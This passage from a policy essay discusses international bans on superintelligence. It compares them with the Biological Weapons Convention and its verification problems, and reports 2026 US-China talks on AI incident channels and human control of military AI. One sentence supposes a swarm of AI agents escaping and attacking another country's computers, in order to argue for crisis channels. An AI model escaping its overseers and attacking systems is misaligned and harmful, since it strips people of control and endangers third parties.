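Even so, the frontier halt is easier to verify, since a regulator can measure computing power much more reliably than it can predict superintelligence. Countries would probably be more willing to sign the narrow ban. Negotiators could get some of both advantages by adding a cap on training compute like Aguirre's to a narrow ban, which would give inspectors a number to check.

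### A ban that left most biology alone

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids some uses of a technology and allows others. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Medicine and biology have advanced enormously under the convention, and supporters of a superintelligence-only ban want roughly the same outcome for AI.

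The convention didn't provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

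Countries later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk. AI companies and armed forces would have similar objections to inspectors in their data centers.

The comparison with biological weapons is too pessimistic about inspection. A biologist can grow a dangerous germ in equipment that looks much like a vaccine maker's, but training frontier AI still requires large, conspicuous data centers. Inspectors would therefore have more to look for, at least until better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips.

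The comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention is too optimistic in other ways. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its leaders thought the weapons had little military value. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks AI has little military value. The Soviet program also never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, so other states could still respond when they discovered it 15 years late. A state that discovered a rival's superintelligence that late might have no way to respond.

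### Where talks between the United States and China stand

On May 19, 2026, after Trump visited China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the U.S. and Chinese leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced would limit AI development.

The next step came in September, when Xi visited Washington. Days earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the leading AI powers to open channels for dialogue, as rivals did during the Cold War, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on September 26 both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications.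 The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An incident channel is useful even without a pause. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Scher and colleagues include such channels in their staged route to a halt, alongside much bigger commitments such as advance warning of major training runs.

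Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, rely more on what officials said afterward. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. They still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

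US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

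Even a detailed version of this agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, so either country could obey it while building superintelligence. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since an outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered a strike carefully or simply approved whatever the software recommended.

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. These disputes complicate a verified pause, because the first step would be for China to tell foreign inspectors where its chips are. Chinese officials would have good reason to fear that Washington would use that information to find their suppliers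 and cut them off.
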